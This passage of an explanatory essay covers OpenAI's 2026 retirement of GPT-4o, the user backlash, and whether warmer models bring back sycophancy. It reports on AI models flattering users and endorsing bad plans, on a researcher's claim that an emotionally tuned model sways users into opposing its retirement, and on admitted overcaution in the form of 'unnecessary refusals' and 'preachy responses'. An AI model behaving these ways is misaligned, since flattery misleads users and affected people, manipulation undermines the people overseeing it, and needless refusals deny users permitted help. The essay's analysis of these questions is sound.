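On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that users who wanted the model restored in August had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming off it, and had preferred its style and warmth. OpenAI believed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now met those needs. By Wu's count, GPT-4o was retired 641 days after its release and had been the default model for 451 of those days.

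Users got 15 days' notice, and it is doubtful that this was "plenty." After the August protest, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* had argued that people deserve at least several months to switch models. In May 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 users 30 days' notice and users of o3, an older reasoning model, 90 days.

OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Clubic multiplied this by 800 million users and got 800,000 people. That is a rough upper estimate, because 800 million was ChatGPT's weekly audience and fewer people use it on any one day. But the percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity among paying users, the only ones who could still choose it. If one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. The figure also leaves out anyone who preferred GPT-4o but had stopped using it.

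The February protest was larger than the August one, at least by the number of posts in Wu's data. A petition gathered more than 20,000 signatures. In China, where people need a virtual private network to reach ChatGPT, some users wrote to OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. OpenAI retired the model anyway. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, after which no plan included it, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

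Developers could still reach some versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but not the one people had been talking to. OpenAI withdrew "chatgpt-4o-latest" on 17 February, and Wu found in August 2026 that the company still hadn't released the dated successor it had promised. Without OpenAI's help, outsiders can therefore no longer measure how the March version handled ordinary plans and quarrels.

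The campaign has continued, and on 7 October 2026 a supporter proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods. The Chinese outlet QbitAI covered the proposal in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) and reported that the earliest GPT-4o, from May 2024, would leave the API on 23 October. *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), from the web design site Digital Matters, gives 14 January 2027 as the date for GPT-4o as a whole.

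### Changes of tone in 2026

OpenAI went on adjusting ChatGPT's manner, and its release notes became more specific about it:

- 22 January: GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality became "more conversational".
- 10 February: The same model became "more measured and grounded in tone".
- 3 March: GPT-5.3 Instant used fewer caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing".
- 16 March: GPT-5.3 Instant cut teasers such as "You'll never believe…" and offers that begin "If you want…".
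- 28 May: GPT-5.5 Instant became "more natural in everyday conversations".

These notes are much better than the note for the April update, which mentioned only "subtle changes". Someone who noticed in mid-March that ChatGPT had stopped using teasers could look up the reason. But the notes describe style and give no sycophancy scores, so a reader can't tell from them whether the model became more or less willing to challenge a bad plan.

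OpenAI also admitted that it had overcorrected in places. In its January announcement, it said it was still working on "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". A model that lectures people is no more candid than one that flatters them, and a user who was lectured for asking a harmless question had good reason to miss GPT-4o.

Users complained again late in 2026, when OpenAI began merging ChatGPT's Chat mode with its Work mode, which is meant for getting tasks done. In TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’*, one early user said that all the personality they had crafted was gone and that the constant "would you like me to…" was annoying. The site's reporter asked both modes "How are you?" Work replied politely in two short sentences, while Chat joked about Monday and asked how he was.

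When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November, the model's fans mourned it and called its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). OpenAI had begun training its models against sycophancy long before it released GPT-5.6. The reaction suggests that people become attached to whichever model they are used to, so at least part of the demand for GPT-4o may have had little to do with its flattery.

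OpenAI publishes some figures on related risks, including tests of GPT-6.2 in difficult conversations with teenagers about emotional reliance, eating disorders and age-restricted products. The model followed the company's rules in 91% to 94% of cases, compared with 77% to 80% for GPT-6, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI запускает GPT-6.2*. These are OpenAI's own results, and a model could pass such tests and still overpraise an adult's business plan.

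### Public pressure or personal choice

Public pressure made OpenAI withdraw a flattering model in April and restore one in August. One interpretation is that such pressure can as easily bring sycophancy back as remove it, depending on who is loudest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who makes a more troubling argument, that a model tuned to people's emotions influences them so much that they oppose its retirement.

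The February retirement is evidence against the simple form of this view, because the louder protest failed. OpenAI also never undid GPT-5's training against sycophancy. Critics would need to show that the later, warmer models were more sycophantic on the same test. If GPT-5.1 scored 0.10 on the test where gpt-5-main scored 0.052, much of the sycophancy OpenAI had removed would be back, whereas a score near 0.05 would mean that users got the warmth they asked for without it. Critics would also need to rule out causes other than user pressure, since a training mistake can increase sycophancy too, as OpenAI says happened in April.

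The opposing view is that adults should choose for themselves. OpenAI argued in its first statement on the April update that "a single default can't capture every preference", and in January 2026 it spoke of "treating adults like adults". Of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand, about a fifth asked for more control over which model people use. The argument is persuasive for matters of manner, because nobody else has a reason to object if someone likes emoji and a cheerful greeting.

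Undue agreement is harder to choose knowingly. The students who repaired faulty programs rated the agreeable chatbot about as helpful as the one that corrected them, although it barely helped them. People who pick "Friendly" for its tone could also get more agreement without asking for it. People who defend offering this choice would need to show that the setting changes only the tone, or tell users what else it changes.

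OpenAI could begin by taking the message from the woman who wants to miss her sister's wedding over a forgotten birthday, along with hundreds of similar ones, and running them through each setting. If the model endorsed 20% of the plans on "Efficient" and 22% on "Friendly", she would be choosing little more than a tone. If it endorsed 60% on "Friendly", OpenAI would have to say so in the menu, then find out whether people who had read the warning still chose that setting and were content with the results months later. Even then, her choice would affect her sister, who had no say in it.
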